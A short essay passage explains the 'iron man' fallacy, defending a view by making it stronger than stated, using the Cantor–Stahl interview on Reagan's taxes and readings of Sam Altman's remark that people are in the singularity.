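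Defenders can misrepresent a view too, by making it stronger than it was. Aikin and Casey call this an "iron man". Their example is a 2012 television interview in which the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, was right that he had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower after Reagan's cuts. That is a better claim than the one Cantor made, and it made Stahl look as though she had missed the point.

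When Sam Altman says that people are now in the singularity, a sympathetic listener may explain that he only meant AI is improving very fast. Critics who asked for evidence of runaway self-improvement then seem to have attacked something he never said. Altman may have meant only that, but the listener needs evidence for this interpretation as much as the critics do for theirs. The best evidence in both cases is what Altman has said "singularity" means.
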